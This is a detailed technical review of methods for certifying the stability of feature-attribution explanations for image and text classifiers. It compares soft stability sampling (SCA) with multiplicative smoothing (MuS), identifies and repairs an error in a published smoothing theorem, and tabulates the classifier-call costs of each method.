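Permitting some false certificates only slightly reduces the number of queries needed. At radius 3 there are 529,543 possible additions. If the one failing mask is equally likely to be any of them, a method that queries a tenth of them finds it a tenth of the time. To certify every hard-stable classifier and keep the chance of a false certificate at 10%, a method would have to query about 90% of the additions, or roughly 477,000. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because a hard-stable classifier and one with a single failing mask give identical answers until the method queries that mask.

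The argument assumes that f could be any function. A user may reasonably consider it unlikely that a real network would change its answer on exactly one of half a million masks, but querying the network on a sample of masks cannot prove that assumption.

MuS avoids the problem because its guarantee is about an average over 64 random masks, each of which contributes only 1/64. Even if the base classifier behaves erratically on individual masks, the effect on the average is limited, so a finite number of calls can support a claim about every addition up to the radius. The claim holds only if predictions come from the average rather than the base classifier.

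Another option is to use knowledge of the classifier's internals, which allows a proof to cover many inputs at once. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study explanations that come with such proofs. A central concept is the sufficient reason, a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the remaining features take. This resembles hard stability, but the remaining features may take any value rather than only being blank or visible, any number of them may change, and the prediction is compared with the class of the full input.

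Much of this research looks for the smallest explanation that qualifies, which is usually very hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree and harder still for neural networks. NP-hard problems probably have no efficient general solution. Requiring the prediction to hold only with a chosen probability does not make the search easier. For decision trees, researchers can efficiently find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, but the probabilistic version of this task is NP-hard.

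A larger explanation can be less stable than a smaller one, as the sea turtle example shows. LIME's mask is hard stable at radius 2, but adding three particular patches changes the class from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef". If a user adds only two of them, the class stays the same, but adding the third to this larger mask changes it. The larger mask therefore isn't hard stable even at radius 1, so an algorithm cannot simply add patches and expect stability to improve.

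SCA avoids this difficulty because it only evaluates a mask it is given, and estimating a proportion for a fixed mask is easy. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that the anchors method's greedy search isn't guaranteed to get close to the shortest rule. SCA can't identify the most stable set of 49 patches, but it can compare candidate sets if the user draws enough samples to account for the number compared.

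### How the mask and the blanking affect the rate

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the stability rate is sensitive to how the user turns attribution scores into a mask and to how the masking hides features. They tested only masks of the top 25% of features, and for images they used only square patches.

The 25% cut-off is a convention, so a reader may want to know whether the prediction would survive a slightly looser one. Moving from the top 49 patches to the top 52 adds the next three in the ranking. This is only one of the 518,665 masks that add three patches, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the stability rate at radius 3. Most random additions are of patches ranked well below the cut-off. If the attribution method ranks patches sensibly, these are less likely to affect the prediction, and the rate could be high even though adding the next patch in the ranking changes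 the class. Adding the next three patches one at a time and checking the prediction after each takes only three more calls to the classifier.

The choice of blanking matters because the classifier is tested on mostly blank images. With 49 patches in the explanation and a radius of 3, at least 73% of every image is blank. A zero in raw pixel values is black. Many image networks first subtract the average colour of the training photographs, however, and a zero inserted after that step is a neutral grey. The same network could therefore have two different stability rates for the same photograph and mask, depending on when the zeros are inserted.

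SCA gives a guarantee about the classifier as it stands, but on images that users rarely submit. A network might assign every mostly blank image to the same class, perhaps one whose training photographs have plain backgrounds. Every mask would then have a stability rate of 1 at small radii, whichever patches it contained. The separate consistency check would catch many such cases.

The researchers concede that the certificates do not hold against an adversary, so a directed search is a useful supplement to random sampling where worst cases matter. With access to class scores, one can try each of the 147 patches, keep the one that most lowers the leading class's score relative to the other classes' scores, and repeat this twice more, which takes 438 calls at radius 3. In the example with one decisive patch, the search would find it in the first round. A search that finds nothing does not prove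 hard stability, since a combination of patches may matter even when none of them has much effect alone. The search tests whether a harmful addition is easy to find, while the stability rate measures how common harmful additions are.

### Later work

Soft stability appears to have had little direct follow-up as of October 2026. *Additive Models Explained* (2025), on the computational difficulty of explaining additive models, lists the SCA paper in its references. The survey in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* cites the 2023 paper on MuS for the approach of changing the mask. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) still says that certification of explanations "barely exists". For deep networks, it smooths the attribution map and measures how much the map changes, so its certificates cover a different property from the stability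 rate.

ARES, a method by You and colleagues, applies the same kind of sampling to the step-by-step reasoning of language models. It starts from a set of given statements and a series of claims that a model derived from them. A second model, the entailment model, estimates the probability that a claim follows from a set of premises. But an early mistake can make later steps look valid. For example, a model may copy a fraction wrongly and then solve the resulting equation correctly.

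ARES deals with this by keeping or dropping earlier claims at random. In each run, it includes each given statement with a probability set in advance. It then goes through the derived claims in order, uses the entailment model to estimate how well the claims kept so far support the next one, and keeps that claim with the resulting probability. A doubtful claim is therefore missing from many runs and has less effect on how later steps are assessed. Each claim's score is its average support over N runs.

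The method of You et al. closely parallels SCA. They define "hard soundness", which requires full support for every claim, and replace it with a rate that they estimate by sampling from the possible sets of premises. Hoeffding's inequality still applies because each result lies between 0 and 1, though it is no longer just a yes or no. For a chain with ten derived claims and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula for several estimates gives 265 runs, each with ten calls to the entailment model.

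Across four benchmarks, ARES had an average macro-F1 score of 72.1%, 8.2 points better than the other methods. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. The advantage was greatest on very long artificial chains, where ARES scored 90.3%. On the PRMBench benchmark, asking a language model to judge the whole chain worked about as well as ARES with GPT-4o-mini (0.643 against 0.640) and better with the smaller Qwen3-4B (0.675 against 0.636).

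The statistical guarantee in ARES covers only the sampling error in the score. If the entailment model wrongly accepts an invalid step, more runs only give a more precise estimate based on that mistake. SCA doesn't rely on a separate model, because it samples the same classifier that the certificate describes.

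## The 2025 experiment that compared the two methods

Jin and colleagues compared SCA with MuS, which they describe as the only other algorithm for certifying stability, and reported that "SCA certifies more". SCA does certify larger radii, giving informative results for additions far larger than any MuS can certify, but its guarantee is weaker and covers a different model.

### Models, inputs and explanations

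The researchers used three image classifiers (the Vision Transformer, ResNet50 and the smaller ResNet18) and RoBERTa for text. The images were 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, each divided into a grid of 196 patches. The texts were 10,653 items from six TweetEval tasks: emoji prediction, emotion, hate speech, irony, offensive language and sentiment.

Every explanation consisted of the top 25% of features, as ranked by one of five methods: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, MFABA, or random selection. Integrated Gradients and the newer MFABA calculate their scores from gradients. Random selection shows how stable a mask is when its features are chosen for no reason.

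SCA tested each explanation with 150 random additions, enough to keep the sampling error for a single explanation within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence (ε = δ = 0.1). An average over 2,000 images uses 300,000 results, so by Hoeffding's inequality its sampling error is below 0.3 percentage points at the same confidence. The choice of images matters more, since a different 2,000 could move the average by about two points.

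Short tweets have few tokens to add to an explanation. For radii larger than that number, the researchers repeated the last stability rate, which is correct because the set of permitted additions stops growing. The curves for text therefore contain little new information at large radii. In an earlier draft of the paper, Jin and colleagues give the average length of a tweet in the emotion task as 28 tokens. An explanation of such a tweet has seven tokens and leaves 21 to add, so its stability rate is constant from radius 21 onwards.

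### How a radius became a rate

MuS produces a certified radius for each explanation, while SCA produces a stability rate for each explanation and radius. To plot both on one chart, Jin and colleagues converted the MuS radii into

rate at radius r = (number of inputs with a certified radius of at least r) / (total number of inputs).

The hard stability measure is the share of inputs whose explanations are hard-stable. The stability rate is the share of additions to one explanation that leave the prediction unchanged, which the researchers then average over the inputs. Both quantities run from 0 to 1 and fall as changes to the prediction become more common, but they count partly stable explanations differently. In an example from the draft, a SHAP explanation for a photograph of a cardoon has an estimated stability rate of 96.7% at radius 4, and some of the other additions change the prediction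 to "artichoke". This explanation adds 0.967 to the sum averaged for SCA but nothing to the count of hard-stable explanations.

The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose someone tests two collections of 100 explanations at the same radius and knows the exact result for each.

| Collection | Share that is hard stable | Average stability rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every explanation survives 95% of additions | 0% | 95% |
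| 60 explanations survive all additions, 40 survive half | 60% | 80% |

The first collection is better for a user who expects random additions, and the second is better for a user who needs protection against the worst addition.

If both methods had certified the same classifier, SCA's curve would have been at least as high as MuS's, whatever the data. A hard-stable explanation adds 1 to both the sum of stability rates and the count of hard-stable explanations. Any other explanation adds its stability rate to the sum and nothing to the count. The average stability rate is therefore at least the share of hard-stable explanations, which is the most that MuS, or even a perfect method for certifying hard stability, could certify.

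The chart also has a curve for SCA's own test of hard stability, which requires all 150 samples to agree. Like the MuS curve, it shows a share of inputs, which makes the two look more comparable. But on a single classifier, this curve couldn't be below the MuS curve either, because every hard-stable explanation passes the test, and so do some that are not hard stable.

### Larger radii, weaker statements

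The MuS curves fall to zero beyond a radius of 1/(2λ), the maximum its formula allows. That limit is two patches at λ = 1/4 and four at λ = 1/8. SCA can give a rate at any radius. DebugML describes SCA's guarantees as "orders of magnitude greater" than those of existing methods, and the draft claims radii up to two orders of magnitude larger for the Vision Transformer.

Such comparisons require a radius at which SCA's certificate ends, but SCA has no such radius. A stability rate of 0.4 at radius 147 is as valid a result as a rate of 0.99 at radius 1, but it means that 60% of the additions change the prediction. To get a single radius from SCA, the user must first choose a minimum acceptable rate, and a higher minimum will usually give a smaller radius. The claim of two orders of magnitude doesn't specify a minimum rate.

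The largest radii are also less demanding than they sound. Jin and colleagues point out that adding 100 patches affects more than half of the image, but at radius 100 SCA draws uniformly from all additions of up to 100 patches, and most of these add about half of the 147 available. A typical sample therefore adds 73 or 74 patches, and fewer than one in 10,000 adds more than 96. The curve is practically flat beyond a radius of about 90 because a larger radius hardly changes which masks SCA tests.

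The difference between the guarantees is easier to judge at small radii. In the draft's example, a photograph of a penguin, hard stability guarantees that adding any one patch won't change the prediction, while soft stability covers additions of up to five patches but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The two guarantees also apply to different models, because the hard one holds only for the smoothed classifier's predictions.

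Jin and colleagues did not report an exhaustive check, which would have helped to separate these effects. At radius 2, the limit for MuS at λ = 1/4, the check takes 10,879 classifier calls per image, or about 22 million for all 2,000 images. At a thousand calls a second, this is about six hours per classifier and attribution method. The check would give the exact share of explanations that are hard-stable for the original classifier. Comparing that share with the MuS curve would show how much MuS loses or gains by certifying a smoothed model, and comparing it with SCA's curves would show how much of SCA's advantage comes from the weaker definition.

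It is also unclear whether the MuS curves show deterministic certificates. Jin and colleagues define MuS with independent blanking and mention the structured masks of Xue and colleagues, which make the average exact, but do not say which they used for the certificates. They measured accuracy with 64 independent random masks. If they computed the certificates the same way, the scores contain sampling error and the radii are estimates without a stated confidence.

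### Where MuS was competitive

SCA typically gave stronger results than MuS, especially for images. The exception was RoBERTa at small radii, where Jin and colleagues found that MuS could be competitive, but only with very heavy smoothing (λ = 1/8).

This favours MuS, because a guarantee about every addition is stronger than an equally high average stability rate. It also shows the effect of certifying a smoothed classifier instead of the original. The smoothed classifier can be much more stable, which improves MuS's results in the comparison.

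However, the stability may have little to do with the explanation. If an explanation has seven tokens and the blanking keeps each with probability 1/8, about 39% of the copies that reach RoBERTa are completely blank. Suppose RoBERTa confidently gives every blank copy the same class, and the remaining copies split evenly between that class and one other class. The gap between the two highest scores is then about 0.39. At λ = 1/8, each certified token requires a gap of 0.25, so the blank copies alone would be enough for MuS to certify the addition of one token.

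This would count as a success under the conversion formula, which doesn't require the explanation to yield the same class as the full text. In the 2023 experiments, Xue and colleagues counted an explanation only if it was also consistent. Without that requirement, a classifier that gave every tweet the same label would score 100% at every radius MuS can certify. It is uncertain whether RoBERTa came close to this at λ = 1/8, but a high certified rate at that setting means little without the smoothed model's accuracy and consistency.

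### Differences between explanation methods

For images, SCA showed clear differences between the attribution methods. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than the random baseline. The differences were smaller for RoBERTa, as Jin and colleagues note in their conference summary.

The methods had nearly the same MuS certificates, much as in the 2023 experiments. This is partly because an explanation's certified radius can only be zero, one or two patches at λ = 1/4. The blanking also hides most of the differences between explanations, since each copy shows only about 12 of the 49 selected patches. The small radii alone probably don't explain the similarity, because the draft reports that LIME and SHAP had a sizeable advantage across all radii when measured with SCA.

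The experiment's strongest practical argument for SCA is that its stability rates can help someone choose between LIME and Integrated Gradients for an image classifier, even without a worst-case guarantee. Comparing attribution methods this way is also fairer than comparing SCA with MuS, because it uses the same quantity and the same classifier throughout.

A higher stability rate doesn't prove that an explanation is more accurate. LIME and SHAP typically compute their scores by hiding parts of the input, which resembles the test that SCA applies. Gradient-based methods never hide or uncover whole patches, and this difference may partly explain their lower rates.

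The results for text are harder to interpret. Hate speech, irony and offensive language are yes-or-no tasks, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. With only two classes, even a poorly chosen explanation may preserve the predicted class most of the time, which makes a good one harder to distinguish. Separate results for each task would show whether this is the reason.

### The dispute over accuracy

Xue and colleagues concluded in 2023 that MuS gives strong guarantees "at only a small cost to accuracy". In 2025, Jin and colleagues wrote of "severe performance trade-offs". The draft gives the accuracy of two of the networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on tweets from the emotion task. The final paper used larger datasets, so its accuracy values may differ.

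| Keep probability λ | Vision Transformer | RoBERTa | Largest radius MuS can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 89.3% | 83.4% | none |
| 0.5 | 80.9% | 72.7% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 66.3% | 39.8% | 2 |

"Severe" is a reasonable description of the loss in accuracy. At λ = 0.25, the smoothed Vision Transformer makes about three times as many mistakes as the original, in return for certificates that can cover at most two small patches. RoBERTa loses more than half of its accuracy. The emotion task has four classes, so always choosing the most common label would be right at least 25% of the time.

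But these are probably not the models that the 2023 paper describes. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each network for every λ. The 2025 paper and its appendix describe no such fine-tuning, and the draft states that its stability comparison used "off-the-shelf, non-fine-tuned classifiers". Jin and colleagues omitted one TweetEval task because networks fine-tuned for it "were not readily available", which suggests that they used existing networks rather than training their own.

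This evidence is circumstantial for the accuracy figures, because the draft's statement refers to the stability comparison. Only the code or the researchers could confirm how they prepared the networks. If they used unmodified networks, both papers could be right about the models they tested, because fine-tuning for the blanking may keep the accuracy loss small at some settings, and leaving it out may make the loss severe. Neither paper reports the direct test, which would compare the accuracy of a fine-tuned and an unmodified copy of one network, smoothed at the same λ, on the same images.

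Fine-tuning could also change the certificates, because an unmodified network is often less confident when most of the image is missing. The 2025 comparison may therefore understate what MuS can do when users fine-tune the model as MuS's inventors did. It could instead overstate this if an unmodified network confidently gives nearly blank inputs the same class. Fine-tuning would not change the maximum radius.

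The comparison with unmodified classifiers is the relevant one for a user who cannot retrain a network, because it shows what each method offers for the network as supplied. It is less informative for someone who can fine-tune the network and wants to know how much accuracy they must give up to get a worst-case guarantee.

Xue and colleagues suspect that transformers handle blanking better than ResNets because of their architecture, while Jin and colleagues think random masking during training is the likely reason. The masking explanation fits RoBERTa, which was trained to predict hidden words. Yet in the draft, RoBERTa loses far more accuracy than the Vision Transformer at λ = 0.25. Input length may matter more here, because at that setting a 28-token tweet keeps only seven tokens, while a photograph keeps 49 patches, and neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object.

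### Two patch sizes

The radii in the two papers are in different units because Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 large squares, while Jin and colleagues used 196 small ones. At a given λ, the finer grid reduced the maximum area that MuS could certify by two-thirds. It did not limit SCA in the same way, because SCA has no such maximum.

There is no simple conversion between a certificate for small squares and one for large squares. Three small squares have about the same area as one large square, but they can lie anywhere in the image. An explanation of 16 large squares leaves 48 ways to add one more, while an explanation of 49 small squares leaves 518,665 ways to add three. A certificate for three small squares therefore covers many scattered combinations that a certificate for one large square does not.

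## Mild smoothing combined with sampling

Smoothing and sampling can also be combined, because SCA can test a smoothed classifier as easily as an ordinary one. Jin and colleagues propose what they call mild smoothing, with a keep probability λ of 0.5 or more, a range in which MuS can certify almost nothing. They then measure the stability rate with SCA.

Even light blanking should reduce the influence of an added patch, and accuracy should not drop much because each masked copy still shows most of what the explanation shows.

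### The experiment with 32 masks

Jin and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet images and 200 TweetEval texts, using the same four networks as in their comparison with MuS. For each input, they chose 25% of the features at random as the explanation. They computed every smoothed prediction by averaging over 32 random masks that kept or dropped each feature independently. All the texts had at least 40 tokens, which left at least 30 to add. In a shorter text, adding a moderate number of tokens could reveal nearly all of it.

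Smoothing generally raised the stability rate. ResNet50, ResNet18 and RoBERTa all gained more than the Vision Transformer. The improvement was largest at small radii but continued at radii far beyond those that MuS can certify.

Jin and colleagues ran a smaller version of this experiment for their earlier draft, with 50 images, 50 tweets and λ at 1, 0.8 and 0.6. They concluded that smoothing helps weaker models more, and noted that heavier smoothing did not always give a higher rate. For ResNet18 they also varied the size of the random explanation from 20 to 120 patches. Larger explanations were more stable, and smoothing raised their rates further.

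These results are limited because the experiment used random explanations. For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP already give higher stability rates than random selection, so smoothing has less room to improve them. Finding out whether to smooth a classifier before certifying its LIME explanations would require repeating the experiment with LIME masks.

A higher rate can also occur because a network gives nearly blank images one default class, which makes it look stable whatever the photograph shows. At λ = 0.5, a copy of an image masked to 49 patches shows only 24 or 25 of them on average. ResNet50 lost the most accuracy under blanking in 2023, so part of the ResNets' larger gain could come from a default class. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the smoothed classifier gives the explanation the same class as the full image, which would help settle this.

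### A score as a sum of switches

To explain why smoothing helps, Jin and colleagues fix one image and treat the classifier's score as a function of the mask alone. Let u(α) be the score, between 0 and 1, that the classifier gives a particular class when it receives the image through mask α. Any such function can be written as

u(α) = sum of w(T) · 1_T(α) over all sets T of features,

where 1_T(α) is 1 if the mask shows every feature in T and 0 if it hides any of them. Each term works like a switch that turns on once its whole set is visible, and the weight w(T) is the amount it then adds to the score. Game theorists know these switches as unanimity functions, and Jin and colleagues call them the monotone basis.

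The weights are calculated from the scores, starting with the empty set, whose weight is the score of a blank image. The weight of any larger set is the score when exactly that set is visible, minus the weights of all the smaller sets inside it. The following example has two patches.

| Visible patches | Score | Weight of this set | Weight after smoothing at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
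| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Smoothing multiplies each weight by λ to the power |T|, where |T| is the number of features in T, because a switch stays on only if the random blanking keeps all its features, and it keeps each one independently with probability λ. In the example, the smoothed score with both patches visible is the sum of the last column, 0.45. This equals the mean of the four original scores, because at λ = 0.5 the blanking is equally likely to leave neither patch, only patch 1, only patch 2 or both.

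A classifier that scores 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise has only one nonzero weight, w({1, 2}) = 1, which smoothing turns into λ². The score with both features visible therefore falls from 1 to 0.64 at λ = 0.8 and to 0.25 at λ = 0.5.

Smoothing lowers the score much less for a classifier that needs only one of the two features. Its weights are 1 for each feature alone and −1 for the pair, so the smoothed score is 2λ − λ², or 0.96 at λ = 0.8. Blanking therefore has less effect when the evidence is redundant than when it depends on a combination of features. This may be one reason why mild smoothing reduces the accuracy of image classifiers relatively little, since several parts of a photograph often indicate the same class.

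The standard tool for such functions is the Fourier expansion, which suits noise that flips features at random, hiding visible ones and revealing hidden ones. Random blanking only hides features, and in the Fourier expansion it moves weight from each set to all the smaller sets inside it, which makes the algebra hard to follow. Jin and colleagues also tried a modified Fourier expansion and proved that smoothing reduces the variance of the score over random masks. But variance over all masks does not show how often the prediction survives small additions to one particular explanation, so they turned to the monotone basis.

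### The theorem on smoothed stability

The theorem uses a simplified test for whether a prediction has changed. Let γ be the distance from the explanation's score u(α) to the decision boundary, the score at which the class changes. The prediction counts as unchanged under an enlarged mask α′ if the mask's score differs from u(α) by at most γ.

The proof has four steps.

1. By Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the score moves by more than γ is at most the average size of the movement divided by γ.
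2. The score moves because the added features turn on some of the switches. The movement is at most the sum of the absolute weights of those switches.
3. Averaged over all permitted additions, each absolute weight counts in proportion to the chance that a random addition turns its switch on. If Q is the resulting total, the stability rate is at least 1 − Q/γ.
4. Smoothing multiplies each weight by λ to the power |T|, which is never more than λ because T contains at least one feature. The total is then at most λQ, and the smoothed classifier's stability rate is at least 1 − λQ/γ.

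Smoothing multiplies the gap between the lower bound and 1 by λ. If the original bound is 80%, smoothing at λ = 0.8 raises it to 84%, and smoothing at λ = 0.5 raises it to 90%. Weights of larger sets shrink faster than the theorem requires. At λ = 0.9, a single feature keeps 90% of its weight, while a set of five keeps 59%. The draft attributes the benefit of mild smoothing to this suppression of complex interactions.

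### An error in the second step

The second step requires a list of the switches that an addition can turn on. In the May 2025 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues include only the sets that lie entirely within the added features. They omit every set that has some members in the explanation and the rest among the added features.

The classifier that needs both features shows the effect of the omission. If the explanation shows feature 1, adding feature 2 raises the score from 0 to 1. The published formula leaves the switch for {1, 2} off its list, so it gives the change as w({2}), which is zero. With a decision boundary of 0.5 and a radius of 1, the two permitted masks are the original explanation and the one with feature 2 added. The class changes for the second mask, so the true stability rate is 50%, but the formula gives Q = 0 and hence a rate of 100%.

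This example disproves the bound for the original classifier. A more elaborate one shows that the theorem about smoothing is also false as stated. In it, the explanation has 49 patches, and 147 patches lie outside it. The classifier's score for "coral reef" is 1 if the image shows at least one of the 147 outside patches and some but not all of the 49, and 0 otherwise.

- Without smoothing, the explanation is hard stable at every radius. All 49 patches stay visible whatever anyone adds, so the score remains 0.
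- The published Q is also zero. It uses only sets of outside patches, and the score is 0 whenever none of the 49 is visible. The theorem therefore promises a stability rate of 100% after smoothing at any λ.
- At λ = 0.6, nearly every random mask hides some of the 49 patches and keeps others. A single added patch is visible in 60% of the masks, so adding it raises the smoothed score from 0 to about 0.6.

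If the boundary is 0.5, every addition now changes the class. Only the unchanged explanation keeps it, so at radius 3 the stability rate drops from 100% to one in 529,544. A real network is very unlikely to behave like this, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any classifier.

The same faulty step appears in the earlier draft, where Jin and colleagues write it out case by case. The step also invalidates a result on hard stability in the same appendix. That result would certify the explanation {1} in the two-feature example, even though adding feature 2 changes the class. In the abstract for the NeurIPS proceedings, Jin and colleagues still list the analysis of smoothing as a contribution, while on their conference poster they report the experimental gains without the theorem. They don't correct the step in either, so anyone relying on the theorem should first check the proof in the proceedings.

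The May 2025 version has a smaller error in the third step. It labels the factor that multiplies each weight as the chance that an addition has at least |T| features. The formula beside the label correctly gives the chance that an addition contains T, which matches the draft's description. For a single patch at radius 3, with 147 patches to choose from, the correct value is 2%, but the label would mean nearly 100%.

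### Repairing the proof

The repair is to put the missing sets back. When an explanation α grows to α′, the score changes by

u(α′) − u(α) = sum of w(T) over every set T that α′ contains and α does not.

Such a set may overlap with the explanation, as long as at least one of its features is new. Its switch turns on when the addition includes all of T's features outside the explanation, so the absolute weight of T now counts in proportion to the chance that this happens. The new total, Q*, includes everything in the published Q and usually much more. The rest of the proof works as before. Every set in the sum has at least one feature, so smoothing still shrinks the total by at least the factor λ, and the smoothed classifier's stability rate is at least 1 − λQ*/γ.

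In the example that needs both features, the weight of {1, 2} is 1 and half of the permitted masks include feature 2, so Q* = 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the bound for the original classifier is 0%, which is true but useless. At λ = 0.6, the bound for the smoothed classifier is 40%. Its actual stability rate is 100%, because adding feature 2 raises the score only to 0.36. But the smoothed classifier is stable because it can no longer recognise the combination, even when the whole input is visible.

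The larger total makes the theorem much weaker. With 49 patches in the explanation and a radius of 3, the published Q has 529,543 terms. Q* combines each of those sets with every subset of the explanation, which gives about 3 × 10²⁰ terms. The terms are added as absolute values, so positive and negative weights that would cancel in the actual score both count in full. Q* gives a bound of −100% even for the classifier that needs only one of two features, although adding the second feature never changes its prediction. For a real image network, Q* probably exceeds γ by so much that the bounds are negative both before and after mild smoothing.

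Neither total is practical as a certificate. Computing the published Q at radius 3 would require the classifier's score on 529,544 masks, and running it on those same masks with the explanation included would give the exact stability rate. The analysis partly explains why smoothing tends to help, but the measured gains don't depend on it, because SCA estimates the smoothed classifier's stability rate directly.

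### A better bound can hide a lower rate

Even with the repair, the theorem improves only a lower bound. Suppose the bound is 60% and the true stability rate is 95%. Smoothing at λ = 0.5 raises the bound to 80%, but the true rate could fall to 90% without contradicting the theorem. Jin and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that the actual improvement could be better or worse than the bounds suggest, but elsewhere in it they write that smoothing "guarantees at least a factor of λ improvement in stability". DebugML states the result more carefully, as one about a lower bound that agrees with the experiments.

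The theorem also uses the same γ before and after smoothing, but smoothing changes the explanation's score and can bring it closer to the boundary. Suppose a blank image has a score of 0.3 and the patches in the explanation independently add a total of 0.4. The explanation's score is then 0.7, which is 0.2 above a boundary of 0.5. Adding another patch would lower the score by 0.1, to 0.6, and leave the class unchanged.

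At λ = 0.6, the explanation adds 0.24, so its smoothed score is 0.54. Adding the other patch now lowers the score by only 0.06, but this takes it to 0.48 and changes the class. Smoothing has reduced the patch's effect by 40% and the distance to the boundary by 80%. With γ still set at 0.2, this addition would count as harmless under the theorem.

The sets missing from the proof and the shrinking distance both arise because the random masks hide parts of the explanation as well as the added features. If the masks hid only features outside the explanation, the explanation's score and its distance from the boundary would stay the same. The original argument would then also work, provided the weights were calculated with the explanation always visible. But each explanation would need its own smoothed classifier, so there would be no single model to deploy.

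### What the combination gives up

Smoothing the classifier before sampling gives up SCA's main advantage, a result about the unmodified classifier, even if λ is close to 1. The guarantee is still statistical, so the user accepts an altered model without getting the worst-case protection of MuS. Smoothing at λ = 0.5 lowered the Vision Transformer's accuracy by about eight percentage points in the draft, and with 32 masks every prediction takes 32 times as many calls. As with MuS, the attribution method should also run on the smoothed classifier.

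In exchange, the user can choose how much to smooth by measuring the stability rate with SCA at several mild settings and weighing each rate against the accuracy at that setting. Comparing settings requires more samples for the same reason that comparing masks does. For six values of λ and one explanation, 240 random additions per value keep all six estimates within 0.1 of the true rates with 90% confidence.

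Random masks cause a further problem if the classifier draws new ones for each prediction. Suppose a network assigns probability 1 to a single class for every masked copy of an image, and that class is goldfish for 60% of the copies and axolotl for 40%. Averaging over all possible masks always gives goldfish. With 32 fresh masks and ties broken at random, the prediction is axolotl about 13% of the time. Two predictions for the same image therefore disagree 22% of the time, even without an added patch.

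This affects the certificate, because SCA compares every enlarged mask with a single prediction made at the start. If the added patches make no difference, SCA will estimate a stability rate of about 13% when that first prediction is axolotl and about 87% when it is goldfish. The exact smoothed classifier would have a rate of 100%. Testing more additions doesn't remove this discrepancy, because it comes from the 32 masks. Jin and colleagues do not state whether they drew new masks for each prediction or kept the same 32.

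Drawing the masks once and reusing them makes the smoothed classifier deterministic, and SCA's guarantee then applies to that fixed average. The structured masks of Xue and colleagues instead give an exact average at λ = 0.5, using 32 masks and the same number of calls. Jin and colleagues caution that their analysis does not readily extend to such masks, which keep or drop features in a coordinated way. The formula with λ to the power |T| fails for these masks, but the factor λ in the repaired theorem still holds, because a mask shows each feature with probability λ and so shows all the features in T with probability at most λ.

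## Access and classifier calls, method by method

A hospital that uses a classifier through an online service can submit images and read the results. It usually cannot inspect the network's weights or retrain it, and it may not be able to change how the service makes predictions. These limits rule out some certificates, and the price per image can rule out others.

The table assumes 196 patches with 49 in the explanation, 64 masks for each smoothed prediction, and ε = δ = 0.1 for SCA.

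| Method | Access | Output used | Replaces the deployed model? | Fine-tuning | Calls per certificate | Calls per ordinary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing | Queries | Labels | Yes | Usually, for accuracy | 100,100 | 100 to 10,000 |
| MuS | Queries | Scores, or labels as votes | Yes | Often, for accuracy | 64 for all its radii | 64 |
| SCA | Queries | Labels | No | None | 150 per radius, plus 1 | 1 |
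| SCA on a 64-mask average | Queries | Scores, or labels as votes | Yes | Optional | About 9,600 per radius | 64 |
| Exhaustive check | Queries | Labels | No | None | 148 at radius 1; 10,879 at radius 2; 529,544 at radius 3 | 1 |
| Anchors | Queries | Labels | No | None | At least 59 for the final rule, plus the search | 1 |
| Trust region | Queries | Scores | No | None | Up to 100,000 | 1 |
| Certified pixel map from RISE | Queries | Scores | No | None | 600,000 | 1 |
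| Formal verification | Weights and structure | Bounds on the scores | No | None | Not measured in calls | 1 |

The counts for MuS, SCA, the exhaustive check and trust regions exclude the calls that the attribution method makes to produce the explanation.

### What multiplicative smoothing asks of the classifier

DebugML lists "specialized architectures" among the drawbacks of MuS. This is a simplification, because MuS can wrap any classifier that accepts blanked inputs. The hospital could send 64 blanked copies of an image to the service, average the scores, and use the average as its prediction.

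The theorem of Xue and colleagues applies even to a service that returns only labels. It requires scores between 0 and 1, so the user can count each label as a score of 1 for that class and 0 for every other. If 44 of the 64 copies are labeled goldfish and 12 are labeled axolotl, the gap is 32/64, or 0.5, which certifies two patches at λ = 1/8.

The main obstacles are accuracy and deployment. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each network for every λ. A closed service does not allow this, so the hospital would have to accept whatever accuracy the unmodified network achieves on mostly blank images. The guarantee also covers only the wrapped classifier. If the hospital computes the average for an audit but its doctors still see the service's ordinary predictions, the certificate does not apply to those predictions.

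### Linear cost, and where the calls fall

SCA's running time scales linearly with the classifier's running time, which DebugML also presents as an advantage of SCA, but this is true of any method with a fixed number of calls. If one call takes 0.02 seconds, SCA's 150 calls take 3 seconds, MuS's 64 calls take 1.3 seconds, and Gaussian smoothing's 100,100 calls take 33 minutes. A classifier that is twice as slow doubles all three times.

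SCA and MuS differ more in when they make their calls. With MuS, a single set of 64 calls covers every radius the method can certify, but every ordinary prediction from the smoothed classifier also takes 64 calls. SCA needs 150 calls for each radius, but only during the audit, and an ordinary prediction still takes one call.

Plotting the stability rate at 20 radii takes 3,000 calls, plus one for the explanation itself, and each point has its own 10% chance of being off by more than 0.1. If all 20 points must be within 0.1 with 90% confidence, correcting for multiple estimates raises the sample size to 300 per radius, or 6,000 calls in total.

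Which method takes fewer calls overall depends on how many predictions the user certifies. For 1,000 ordinary predictions, MuS takes 64,000 calls and the original classifier takes 1,000. Each certificate adds 64 calls with MuS and 151 with SCA at a single radius, so MuS takes fewer calls overall only if the user certifies more than 724 of the 1,000 predictions. If each SCA audit covers 20 radii, MuS takes fewer calls if the user certifies at least 22 predictions, though it would leave most of those radii uncertified.

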